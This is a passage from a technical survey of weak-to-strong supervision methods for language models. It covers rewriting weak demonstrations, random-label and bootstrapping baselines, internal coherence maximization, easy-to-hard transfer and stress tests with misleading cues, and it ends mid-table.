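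w²W + (1 − w)²S + w(1 − w)(1 − α₀)(1 − c)

where W is the squared distance from b to the target and S is the squared distance from the strong model's default average to the target. As an invented example, take a strong model that uses the pirate concept 10% of the time and one other concept the rest of the time, and a teacher whose vector has length 1 and c = 0.8. W is then 0.4 and S is 1.62. The bound is 0.4 if training follows the weak answers completely, 1.62 if it ignores them, and about 0.35 at the best compromise. Collecting more weak answers cannot lower it, because the teacher and the default model are both wrong on average. Random noise is less serious. If the weak answers are right on average, fine-tuning on them does approach the target, but it needs more data than gold answers would.

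The alternative is to have the strong model rewrite the answers. The researchers set aside a few weak answers as examples and put them in a prompt, followed by one of the remaining questions without its weak answer. The strong model writes a new answer, and they repeat this for every question. Finally, they fine-tune the strong model on the new answers. If m is the number of examples in each prompt, n the number of rewritten answers and d the number of dimensions of x, the error is at most, up to a constant factor,

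dσ²/n + Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) e^(−mρ)

where the sum runs over the wrong concepts. For a biased teacher ρ is c²/(36σ²), and for a noisy one it is 1/(16(σ² + τ²)). The first term is the ordinary error from a limited amount of training data. The second is the chance of inferring the wrong concept, which shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, though more slowly with a worse teacher.

In the invented example, with σ² = 0.1, the second term is about 3.7 for 5 examples and 0.007 for 40. The value for 5 examples is too large to guarantee anything. If c were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the same result would require four times as many examples. The experiments used two to five examples per prompt, so the theorem explains the direction of their results better than the size. A paragraph of pirate talk is presumably much stronger evidence about the concept than one noisy number.

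The guarantee also depends on which concepts the theory leaves out. The vector b must be perpendicular to every wrong concept, so the teacher's mistakes never count as evidence for a different way of answering. The theory has no concept for a pirate who gets films wrong. If it did, more examples could favour that concept, as with the literal-minded labeller. Somerstep and colleagues recognise this danger in an appendix that replaces the linear functions with the hidden-concept documents of Xie and colleagues, where they add an assumption to exclude weak text that matches a wrong concept exactly.

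### Style, facts and arithmetic

For the pirate experiments, the weak models answered 100 general questions as pirates. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini rewrote these answers with five examples in its prompt, and the researchers then fine-tuned the same model on the rewritten answers. They tested the fine-tuned model on two sets of 100 questions that did not mention pirates, and GPT-4o graded the content and style of each reply from 1 to 10.

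Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 directly on the weak answers taught it their style but made the content of its answers worse. When the researchers asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 listed several. After training on Falcon-7B's answers, it wrote in pirate talk that it would come up with rhymes, but gave none.

The table compares rewriting with two methods adapted from Burns and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini is the strong model, and the questions come from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In the chain, GPT-3.5 trains on the weak model's answers, and GPT-4o-mini then trains on GPT-3.5's answers. The mixed method, a stand-in for the confidence loss, pairs every training question with an answer from the weak model and one from the strong model. Each cell shows the content score, then the style score.

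| Weak model | Rewritten answers | Chain of models | Weak and strong answers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

Only the rewritten answers gave good scores for both content and style with most teachers. On the second test, AlpacaEval, which consists of everyday requests, rewriting removed the errors but also lost some of the style. Content scores were between 8.1 and 8.3, but style scores ranged from 4.1 to 6.7, while the chain reached 8.7 for style with its best teacher.

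Somerstep and colleagues chose pirate talk, a favourable case, because it has nothing to do with accuracy and they could score the two separately. In another experiment, the target behaviour was harder to separate from accuracy. They wanted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini to write about women more often in stories about male-dominated jobs. Their weak answers were biographies of famous women into which a GPT model had inserted factual errors. When the strong model had to infer what these examples had in common, it picked up harmful values from them, because the errors misrepresented what the women had achieved.

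The researchers therefore showed it one flawed biography at a time and asked it to improve the text. After training on the improved versions, GPT-3.5 wrote about women in 96% of its stories, up from 71%, and its accuracy on biographies stayed at 9.0 out of 10, whereas training on the flawed versions had lowered it to 7.8. But with the flawed answer in the prompt, some errors survived. One improved biography restored Judith Love Cohen's profession, aerospace engineer, but still credited her with helping to save the crew of the "Arctic Explorer 13", a ship the GPT model had invented when inserting the errors. This kind of copying can't happen with the pirate prompts, which never contain the answer that the strong model is replacing.

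For mathematics, the team reused the weak solutions from Yang and colleagues, with three examples per prompt for GSM8K and two for MATH. Training GPT-3.5 directly on the weak solutions often made it substantially worse. Training it on the rewritten solutions improved it with all three teachers on both datasets, which meets Somerstep and colleagues' requirement that weak supervision leave the strong model better than it was without it. GPT-4o-mini gained little. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were both post-trained and already wrote worked solutions when asked, so the examples had less to bring out than in a base model such as Llama2-70b.

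### What rewriting leaves behind

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, asked whether any method could do better than rewriting. They dropped the requirement that concepts be linear functions but kept the main assumption that the strong model and the target use the same concepts and differ only in how often they use each one. The weak answers are distorted versions of the target's, and the strong model has no information about the distortion. A method is consistent if its result approaches the target as the number of weak answers and samples from the strong model grows. The paper proves that neither fine-tuning on weak answers nor rewriting them is consistent in this setting.

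For rewriting, the reason lies in how often the new answers follow concept k:

share of k = Σⱼ q(j) × P(k | j)

Here q(j) is how often the target uses concept j, and P(k | j) is the probability that the strong model settles on k after seeing examples produced from j. The shares match the target's only if the strong model's mistakes about the concept cancel out, which they cannot do when the target is a single concept. If five pirate examples lead the strong model to answer as a pirate 90% of the time, a tenth of the rewritten answers will be in its ordinary manner, however many it rewrites.

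This seems to contradict the 2024 theorem, in which the risk of inferring the wrong concept disappears. But the theorem lets the number of examples in each prompt grow, while the new proof holds it fixed and increases only the number of rewritten answers. Longer prompts would reduce the remaining error. That error is also fairly harmless in the pirate case, where the wrong concepts are the strong model's own default ways of answering. The resulting answers sound less like a pirate than they should but are no less informed, which fits the lower style scores on AlpacaEval.

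The consistent method that Somerstep and colleagues describe instead keeps the weak answers out of both the prompt and the training data. It sorts the strong model's samples and the weak answers into concepts separately, then matches each weak concept to the nearest strong one. The final model mixes the strong model's concepts in the proportions found in the weak answers. The method works only if the concepts can be told apart from the data and the weak version of each concept is closer to its correct counterpart than to any other strong concept.

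They call the procedure idealised and warn that it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematics. In a toy test, they clustered answers from a model they assumed mixed a wanted and an unwanted persona, then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the cluster closest to the weak answers. GPT-4o-mini learned the wanted persona without losing accuracy, whereas rewriting transferred it only partly. But the method can select only answers that the strong model already gives sometimes, and they assumed in the toy test that it does.

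The paper also compares methods on GSM8K, where GPT-3.5 did worse after training on rewritten solutions than after training on solutions by GPT-4o. Rewriting may do less harm than this gap suggests, because GPT-4o is a stronger model and its solutions could have taught GPT-3.5 something new.

### Passing on a plan without the answer

A strong model can also describe the weak answers and then work from the description alone. In a variant of the pirate experiment, it first summarized the style of the examples in one sentence, then answered new questions with that sentence as an instruction. Training on these answers improved the style scores without lowering the content scores. The weak model's factual errors could carry over to the new answers only if the summary contained them.

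*Beyond Examples* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does something similar for reasoning. Its method solves 200 sample problems by searching over sequences of five kinds of step, such as analysing the problem, dividing it into parts or checking a result. It keeps the best sequences as templates, without numbers or answers. For a new problem, the strong model follows several templates that suited problems of similar complexity, and a separate procedure picks the best of its solutions.

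With templates built by Llama2-7B, GPT-4o's accuracy on MATH rose from 77.2% to 79.6%, and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 76.2% to 80.0%. It is unclear how much of these gains came from the weak model. The baseline was a majority vote over four attempts without the templates, and an ordinary few-shot prompt also brought Qwen2.5-14B to 80.0%. The procedure for picking solutions also helps by itself. On Llama3-8B, replacing it with a random choice lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points, twice GPT-4o's gain. GPT-4o reached 84.8% in the paper's standard set-up, so templates from a weak model may be worse than those from a better one.

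*Weak-to-Strong In-Context Optimization of Language Model Reasoning* keeps the full weak answers but deliberately varies their quality. Three copies of Gemma-2 2B, fine-tuned to reason with different degrees of efficiency, each write a response, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct is asked to produce a better one from them. The paper reports an improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Because the copies differ in how many steps they take, a gain could come from the contrast between their answers, even if the copies have no knowledge that the larger model lacks.

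## Experiments with random, self-made and easier examples

When a strong model does well after seeing a weaker model's answers, it may have learned from their content or may only have needed to see what the task looked like. Randomly labelled examples help separate these explanations. They also provide a baseline for the model's own answers and for correct answers to easier problems, which are two other substitutes for gold examples.

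### Random labels as a control

Shrivastava and colleagues tested base models on four tasks with two possible answers each. In their version of GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to an arithmetic problem is correct. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot responses is more helpful and harmless, and in Gender, it decides which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the rest. In each prompt, they randomly labelled half of the examples "True" and half "False", so about half of the labels were right.

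On the first three tasks, two such examples recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and many-shot prompting with gold labels. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within a point of its accuracy with gold examples. On GSM8K, four random examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to about 61%, and further ones didn't help. With 16 gold-labelled examples it reached about 68%, so most of the gain came from seeing the task and only about seven points depended on correct labels.

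This model would have to score above 61% on GSM8K with a weak labeller's examples before anyone could credit the labels themselves. Few weak-supervision experiments include such a check, and the test of Llama2-70b with Gemma-2b's solutions did not.

The size of the gap also depends on small details of the prompt. The prompts in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, whose datasets Shrivastava and colleagues reused, ended with a space. Llama models usually treat a space as part of the word that follows it, so after a trailing space they tend to produce a number. Removing the space raised zero-shot accuracy a little and accuracy with random labels more.

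Random labels can also lower accuracy, and on Gender they took it well below the zero-shot level. Even gold examples added only about three points there, so the model had little to gain from seeing the task. Liu and colleagues found a much larger loss on two tasks with 28 and 77 categories. Llama 3 8B's average score on them fell from 21.4 zero-shot to 2.5 with 16 randomly labelled examples. With 77 categories, a random label is right only about once in 77 times, compared with half the time when there are two. The small losses that Min and colleagues found with random labels therefore may not extend to every classification task.

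### Turning predictions into examples

Bootstrapping replaces the random labels with the model's own predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues used this procedure for prompting:

1. Have the model label a random batch of training items zero-shot.
2. Build prompts from eight of these predictions, four "True" and four "False", and use them to label a second batch.
3. Build prompts of 128 examples from the second batch of predictions, and use them on the test items.

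Nobody supplies a correct label at any stage. On Alpaca, random labels left little room for improvement. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that with gold examples, while on GSM8K it took at least two rounds to improve accuracy much. On Gender, one round was enough to match gold examples. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points, and it made little difference whether the first round used no examples or randomly labelled ones.

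A model can improve by reading its own answers, even though they contain no new information. Bootstrapping takes the more probable label each time instead of sampling one, which favours whichever interpretation of the task is already more probable. If a Bayesian predictor instead sampled labels from its own probabilities and then read them, its predictions would stay the same on average, a property that Falck and colleagues tested with coin flips.

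Suppose a model gives 60% of its weight to the rule "label by what the reviewer means" and 40% to "label by the literal wording". Each rule gives its own label a probability of 0.9, so the model labels a review that attacks a film with sarcastic praise "negative" with a probability of 58%. If it labels two such reviews "negative" and we put them in its prompt, the odds in favour of the first rule rise from 1.5:1 to about 120:1, and the probability of "negative" on a new review of this kind rises to 89%. With the initial weights reversed, the model would probably label the two reviews "positive", and putting them in the prompt would lower the probability of "negative" from 42% to 11%. Bootstrapping strengthens the model's leading guess about the task, so it helps only if that guess is the intended one.

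Shrivastava and colleagues got better results by also making each batch of predictions logically consistent. For instance, two proposed solutions to a GSM8K problem can't both be right if they give different numbers. The procedure accepts the solution the model is most confident in and any others that reach the same number, and rejects the rest. With consistency added, bootstrapping closed 83% to 100% of the gap to many-shot prompting with gold labels.

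The TruthfulQA result is probably too favourable, because the consistency rule there depends on the gold labels and so couldn't be applied to questions whose answers are unknown. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are four of the proposed answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. All four have the same gold label, so the rule requires the model to give them the same label. If the model correctly labels London as wrong, it gets the other three right as well.

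Liu and colleagues select predictions by confidence instead. They start with random labels or invalid worked solutions, have the model answer up to about 1,000 training questions, keep the most confident answers as the next examples, and repeat this four times. For reasoning problems, they measure confidence as the share of sampled solutions that reach the same final answer. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, using accuracy for the arithmetic problems and macro-F1, a score averaged over categories, for the others.

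| Task | No examples | Random or invalid examples | Self-made examples | Gold examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 classification tasks, 8 examples | 40.7 | 50.3 | 63.2 | 56.6 |
| 2 tasks with many categories, 16 examples | 21.4 | 2.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 2 sets of arithmetic problems | 53.5 | 38.9 | 64.2 | 62.2 |

The self-made examples did better than gold ones in every row, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The method chose its examples from the whole training set, whereas the gold examples were a random sample or a fixed set. Choosing gold-labelled examples by confidence too would show whether the labels or the selection made the difference. Selecting by confidence also has limits, since on some tasks the model's confidence in the chosen examples rose from round to round while their accuracy fluctuated or fell. Mistral 7B, the other model tested, did worse on arithmetic with self-made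 examples than with gold ones (49.0% against 53.4%).

Llama 3 8B could recover from starting examples that reasoned badly about the right problem, but not from examples that showed the wrong task. When the steps in the example solutions were out of order, it solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems at first and 51.8% after four rounds, compared with 55.0% with gold examples. When the solutions had nothing to do with the problems, it solved 3.9% at first and 2.8% after four rounds, compared with 44.3% with no examples.

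### Searching for labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced a more elaborate method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels that fit together. It gives each possible set D a score:

score(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled items in D) − contradictions in D

The first term is mutual predictability. To calculate it, the method removes each label yᵢ in turn, puts all the other labelled items in the prompt, and measures the probability the model assigns to the missing label given the input xᵢ. The sum is high when the labels all seem to follow one rule. The constant α weights this sum relative to contradictions. Without the second term, the search could score highly by giving every item the same label, which is perfectly predictable. On Alpaca, it almost always did this when the researchers removed the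 consistency requirement.

Trying every possible set is infeasible, so ICM starts with eight randomly labelled items and builds the set one label at a time. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), where the temperature T starts at 10 and declines. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has a 61% chance of being kept at the start but less than 1% when T has fallen to 1. Because ICM can also relabel items, it can correct early mistakes. On TruthfulQA, starting with eight wrong labels lowered the final accuracy only moderately.

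The researchers used the finished labels both in many-shot prompts and for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models reached 77.0% on GSM8K and 90.9% on TruthfulQA, compared with 48% and 60% zero-shot and 78.1% and 92.0% with gold labels. Most of this improvement doesn't seem to require the search, because Shrivastava and colleagues recovered 91% to 99% of the gap between untrained and gold fine-tuned models with consistent bootstrapping alone.

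On Alpaca, the model did better when fine-tuned on ICM's labels (68.0%) than on the dataset's human training labels (65.5%). Each of those human labels came from one annotator. The test labels came from a majority vote of four people, so they were more reliable.

The gender dataset directly tests weak human demonstrations. Five annotators were right on about 60% of the test pairs and 53.8% of the 48 training pairs used in the prompt. ICM and gold labels both reached about 80%, while the prompt with the human labels did clearly worse. However, only about 26 of those 48 human labels were correct, which is barely above chance, and random labels hurt performance on this dataset. We therefore can't infer from this result how the model would perform with labels from people who are right 70% or 80% of the time.

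In a control experiment, the researchers corrupted gold labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's labels, then put each set in many-shot prompts. ICM's labels worked substantially better. The researchers suggest that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. The model would also have made many of ICM's mistakes without any examples, so copying them does little harm, while a random error can mislead it on an item it would have got right. A weaker supervisor's errors differ from both kinds because they follow a pattern, but not the strong model's.

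### A preference the model could not guess

Self-made examples can only express an idea that the model already has. To show this, the researchers invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. They asked Llama 3.1 70B only which poem was better. As they expected, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

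Even weak demonstrations from the person could have helped in the poem test. If someone's labels favour the sun poem 70% of the time, they contain information about the preference that the model can't produce by labelling any number of examples itself. However, the researchers didn't compare weak demonstrations with the model's own labels on this test.

Truth and helpfulness are different because a model trained on human text has presumably met them many times. But it has also met other ideas that people apply consistently, such as popular beliefs that are false. In Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, a theoretical account of ICM, bootstrapping and related methods treats them all as a search for coherence, which it defines as

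coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(yₙ | xₙ, the labelled items before n)

This differs from mutual predictability because each label depends only on the earlier ones, so the sum is the log-probability of the whole set of answers. In their theory, a highly coherent set can be described in few bits using the pretrained model. They prove that a guarantee on worst-case accuracy is strongest when the model's prior is as close as possible to the process that produced the true answers. They note that the method with the best guarantee may not work best in practice.

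Under this definition, coherence can also favour the wrong rule. In the film review example, suppose the model can predict each label with probability 0.95 if the labels follow the literal wording, but only 0.90 if they follow the reviewer's meaning, because sarcasm is harder to judge. Over 100 reviews, the literal labels have an advantage of 100 × log₂(0.95/0.90), or about 7.8 bits, which is enough to outweigh a prior of more than 200 to 1 in favour of the intended rule. Adding unlabelled reviews would make this worse, since each one adds to the literal rule's advantage.

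In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a model's accuracy rose and then fell as it kept revising its own examples. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answered 100 GSM8K problems, then rewrote its answers over 40 rounds, using some of its other answers as examples. In the best of four settings, accuracy on these problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% by the last round, averaged over 100 runs. Accuracy in each run's best round, typically around the 20th, averaged 45.9%, so about half of the gain was lost by the end.

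The peak is also optimistic, because picking the best of 40 rounds requires gold answers. Meta reports 44.4% on GSM8K for the same model in a different test set-up, so the self-made examples may mainly have recovered ability that the original prompt did not bring out. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent but poor. To prevent this, the researchers gave the original prompt and the current examples equal weight when sampling new answers.

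### Reproduction, cost and larger datasets

Shrivastava and colleagues had similar trouble when they ran the published code for ICM in 2026. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 items. On Gender, accuracy reached about 65% and then gradually fell to about 60%. The original researchers confirmed that the settings matched theirs, and other groups told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would require gold labels, which an unsupervised method isn't supposed to have.

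The search also takes a lot of compute. Each step recalculates the probability of every label already in the set, so the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of items. Labelling 256 items takes at least about 33,000 runs, and 1,000 items would take about half a million. With Llama 3.1 70B on four H200 chips, the search took hours to label 256 items. Bootstrapping with prompts of up to 128 examples labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

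A variant of ICM replaces the long prompts with fine-tuning, which takes less compute. This variant labelled 5,000 pairs of responses using the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model trained on these labels was then used to train an assistant. A separate reward model rated this assistant about the same on average as one trained with production-grade human labels. The ICM-trained assistant was better at chat and safety, and worse at maths and coding.

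Gold labels help more when there are more of them. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets for GSM8K and Alpaca from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained around 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. They conclude that the model learns something new from long training runs on gold labels that it can't learn from self-labelling. Comparing methods on a small dataset can hide this difference.

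### A model's own solutions, or no solutions

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, tried two other ways to replace human solutions, mostly with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In Reinforced ICL (in-context learning), the model writes several solutions to each training problem, and the researchers keep those that reach the known final answer and put them in the prompt instead of human ones. The method still needs known final answers, so it replaces only the human-written reasoning.

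In unsupervised ICL, the prompt lists many problems without solutions, followed by an instruction or a few worked examples that show the answer format. If a model already has the knowledge it needs, the problems alone might be enough to show which knowledge to use.

Reinforced ICL and Unsupervised ICL both outperformed prompts with the same number of human solutions on competition problems from MATH. Reinforced ICL levelled off after about 25 examples, around 5 points above the prompts with human solutions, which became less effective beyond about 125 examples. On eight algorithmic tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a standard prompt with three human solutions scored 72.1% on average, Unsupervised ICL 77.1% and Reinforced ICL 83%. Unsupervised and Reinforced ICL used up to 100 problems, so their advantage comes partly from longer prompts. On a few tasks, however, three of the model's own solutions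 worked better than three human ones.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Reinforced ICL always beat the zero-shot score of 38.8%, while the results for prompts of unsolved problems followed no clear trend. Agarwal and colleagues expect Unsupervised ICL to do poorly when the outputs are needed to specify the task, as they would be for the sun poems. Min and colleagues had found that examples without labels were no better than no examples, but their prompts lacked a separate demonstration of the answer format, and their models were far less capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

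### Correct answers to easier problems

People who can't solve a hard problem can often still write correct solutions to easier ones. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested how well such solutions work as examples for hard test questions. They took the gap between a model's zero-shot score and its score with correctly labelled hard examples, and measured the share of it that easy examples recovered. In one case, the examples were maths problems that take two or three steps, and the test problem took up to eight. In the test problem, John commutes 30 miles each way, five days a week for 50 weeks, in a hired car that costs $2 a mile, and gives the driver a $150 bonus every month. Llama 2 70B correctly calculated that he pays $31,800 a year.

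The paper's main finding is that easy examples recover 70% to 100% of the gap. This finding covers both prompting and fine-tuning, but the table gives only the prompting results for Llama 2 70B, with up to 10 examples per prompt.

| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | Share recovered | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | School grade | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
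| ARC | Cognitive skill required | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| MMLU (science and maths) | High school or college | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| StrategyQA (trivia) | Reasoning steps | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | Reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

The ARC results are fairly precise when difficulty means school grade, but the others are much less certain. The interval for StrategyQA includes zero, so on this test alone the easy examples might not have helped at all. The uncertainty is partly due to the small hard test sets, with only 427 questions for StrategyQA and 333 for GSM8K. The gains from examples are also small on some tasks, so a small change in any score has a large effect on the ratio. On ARC, for instance, examples raised accuracy across all difficulty levels only from 85.9% to 91.8%.

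The 79% recovery on GSM8K may come more from showing the model the format than from any transfer from easy arithmetic to hard. Llama 2 70B solved 4.8% of all the problems zero-shot and 56.2% with eight worked examples. As in the test with Gemma-2b's solutions, such a low zero-shot score probably means that the base model wasn't writing proper solutions, and easy examples can correct that about as well as hard ones.

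Hase and colleagues tested this possibility on MMLU and StrategyQA with trivially simple questions in the same format. In three of four comparisons, the best prompt with real examples did significantly better than the others, so format wasn't the whole explanation there. They did not run this control on GSM8K or with written reasoning. In the StrategyQA test, hard examples oddly gave Llama 2 70B no benefit.

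Two of the paper's practical arguments for easy data come from experiments with linear probes rather than prompting. On MMLU, when hard questions were mislabelled twice as often as easy ones, easy data gave better results once about 10% of its labels were wrong. Easy data was also often better when hard data cost twice as much to collect. It is unknown whether the same trade-offs hold for prompting, because wrong labels in a prompt can affect a model quite differently from the same share of wrong labels in a training set.

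### How far the examples can be from the problem

Examples become less useful as the difference in difficulty between them and the test questions grows. On college science and maths, high-school questions in the prompt gave Llama 2 70B 97% of the benefit of hard examples. In a further test, questions for 13- to 14-year-olds (8th grade) gave 74%, and questions for 8- to 9-year-olds (3rd grade) gave 57%. However, the 3rd- and 8th-grade questions came from a different dataset and covered only science, so the subject changed along with the difficulty.

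In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used prompting with easy examples as a baseline for methods that involve training. They tested Llemma, a family of base models for mathematics, and counted levels 1 to 3 of MATH as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The worked solutions came from two datasets, PRM800K and MetaMath. The table shows accuracy on 500 problems from all five levels.

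| Model and source of solutions | Prompt: all levels | Prompt: level 5 only | Prompt: easy levels only | Fine-tuned on easy levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PRM800K | 12.8% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 19.8% |
| 7B, MetaMath | 16.4% | 16.6% | 14.2% | 30.0% |
| 34B, PRM800K | 18.6% | 15.8% | 18.2% | 24.8% |
| 34B, MetaMath | 20.6% | 21.8% | 19.8% | 32.2% |

The difficulty of the examples in the prompt made little difference. Using only easy examples instead of level 5 ones lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points, or 12 problems, and with PRM800K the easy examples did slightly better. Fine-tuning on the easy problems raised accuracy far more than putting a few of them in a prompt. Both findings fit the idea that a short prompt mainly identifies the task, while training on many good solutions also makes the model better at it.

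These figures don't show how well the models did on hard problems alone, because over 40% of MATH is at the easy levels. The comparison also has no zero-shot score, so it doesn't measure how much any prompt helped. Sun and colleagues got their best results by training a separate model on easy problems to evaluate solutions, then using it to choose among many attempts at each problem. The 34B model reached 52.5% this way, which suggests that the ability to judge solutions transfers to harder problems better than the ability to write them.

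More recent evidence from fine-tuning is less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how often thousands of language models had answered them correctly. They used a standard formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

where θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. They divided each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference grew, sometimes leaving the model worse than it was zero-shot. After training on the easiest level of MMLU-Pro, for instance, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct improved on other easy questions but did much worse in the upper half of the range.

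This doesn't directly contradict the prompting results. The models already followed instructions, so they had less to gain from learning the format, and five passes over a small training set can damage a model in ways that a prompt can't. Kordi and colleagues also measured difficulty for models, which was only weakly related to difficulty for people on most datasets. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Many questions that people find easy are therefore hard for models, which may partly explain why questions that are easy for people worked so well as examples for Hase and colleagues.

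A weak language model supervisor might not have this advantage, since the problems it can solve are probably easy for the strong model too. People may also have less of an advantage outside standard benchmarks. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual datasets make both easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods look better than they are.

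## Tests built to make the steering fail

According to Canavan and colleagues, the usual test datasets have three properties that can let a method score well with little guidance. Nothing about the items stands out to the model more than whether an answer is true, about half of the answers are true, and every question has a definite answer. The model's first guess about the task is therefore usually the intended one. They removed each property in turn, then tested methods that use either no labels or labels only for much easier items.

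### Which feature the model picks

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one prompt, every review labelled 1 was positive and about a film, and every review labelled 0 was negative and about a restaurant, so the labels could stand for sentiment or subject. On new reviews where the rules disagreed, both the base model and an instruction-tuned version strongly favoured sentiment. Even a poor labeller's examples should therefore work on a sentiment benchmark, because the model already favours the right rule. On tasks with pairs of texts, the base model tended to use shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version did the standard task.

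*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports that newer models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, were also less accurate when the examples fitted several rules than when they fitted only one. The gap generally grew with more examples.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, had already shown that a method without labels may find the wrong feature. They studied contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced for questions with a well-defined answer. CCS trains a probe, or simple classifier, on a model's activations. For each question, the probe gives a probability p₊ that "yes" is the true answer and a probability p₋ that "no" is. Training minimises

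[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when one of them is 0. A probe can meet both conditions by tracking truth or any other two-valued property of the question. For instance, let h be 1 for prompts that end in "Banana" and 0 for prompts that end in "Shed". A probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a loss of zero.

Farquhar and colleagues added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Many of the resulting probes separated the prompts by which word had been added, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompts instead included the opinion of Alice, described as an expert, the probes followed her opinion.

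Another of their experiments resembles weak demonstrations more closely. In the prompt's examples, Alice sorted texts by topic and got only the ones about companies wrong, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, while doing well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods mostly gave the correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues expected better consistency checks to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups or believers in different superstitions think can help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

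### A professor who is right half the time

Canavan and colleagues tested prompts as well as probes. They asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to judge which of two solutions to a GSM8K problem was more correct. The prompt contained either no examples or examples with random labels, gold labels, or labels the model had produced itself through bootstrapping. They then added a sentence saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random.

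Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. When the researchers instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions, most lost less than 5 points, and when they changed its tense, most lost less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

The average probably understates the effect. The professor can mislead the model only by endorsing the wrong solution, which happens on about half of the items. If the endorsement does no harm on the other half, an overall loss of 10 points means a loss of at least 20 points on the items where the professor is wrong.

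The earlier problem about roommates shows how such errors could build up. Bob has 10 roommates, and John has five more than twice as many. Suppose Response 1 gives the correct answer, 25, Response 2 gives 15, and the prompt gives 15 as a professor's answer. The model has to label the claim that Response 1 is more correct "True" or "False". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it puts 35% of its weight on the rule "judge by correctness", under which "True" has a probability of 0.9, and 65% on "judge by the professor's answer", under which "True" has a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of "True" is then 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.1, or 38%, so the model labels the claim "False".

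Suppose the model labels eight problems like this one and sides with the professor every time. The professor is right about only four of them, so half of the labels are wrong. If bootstrapping puts these labels in the next prompt, all eight fit the professor rule and only four fit the correctness rule, so they favour the professor rule by 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The probability of "True" for the roommates problem falls from 38% to 10%, which makes the model more confident in "False". A check for contradictions doesn't catch the wrong labels, because the model calls the reversed claim "True" when we swap the two responses.

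The same calculation shows when labels from a person would help.

| Labels in the prompt | Labels that fit correctness | Labels that fit the professor's answer | Probability of the right label where the professor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
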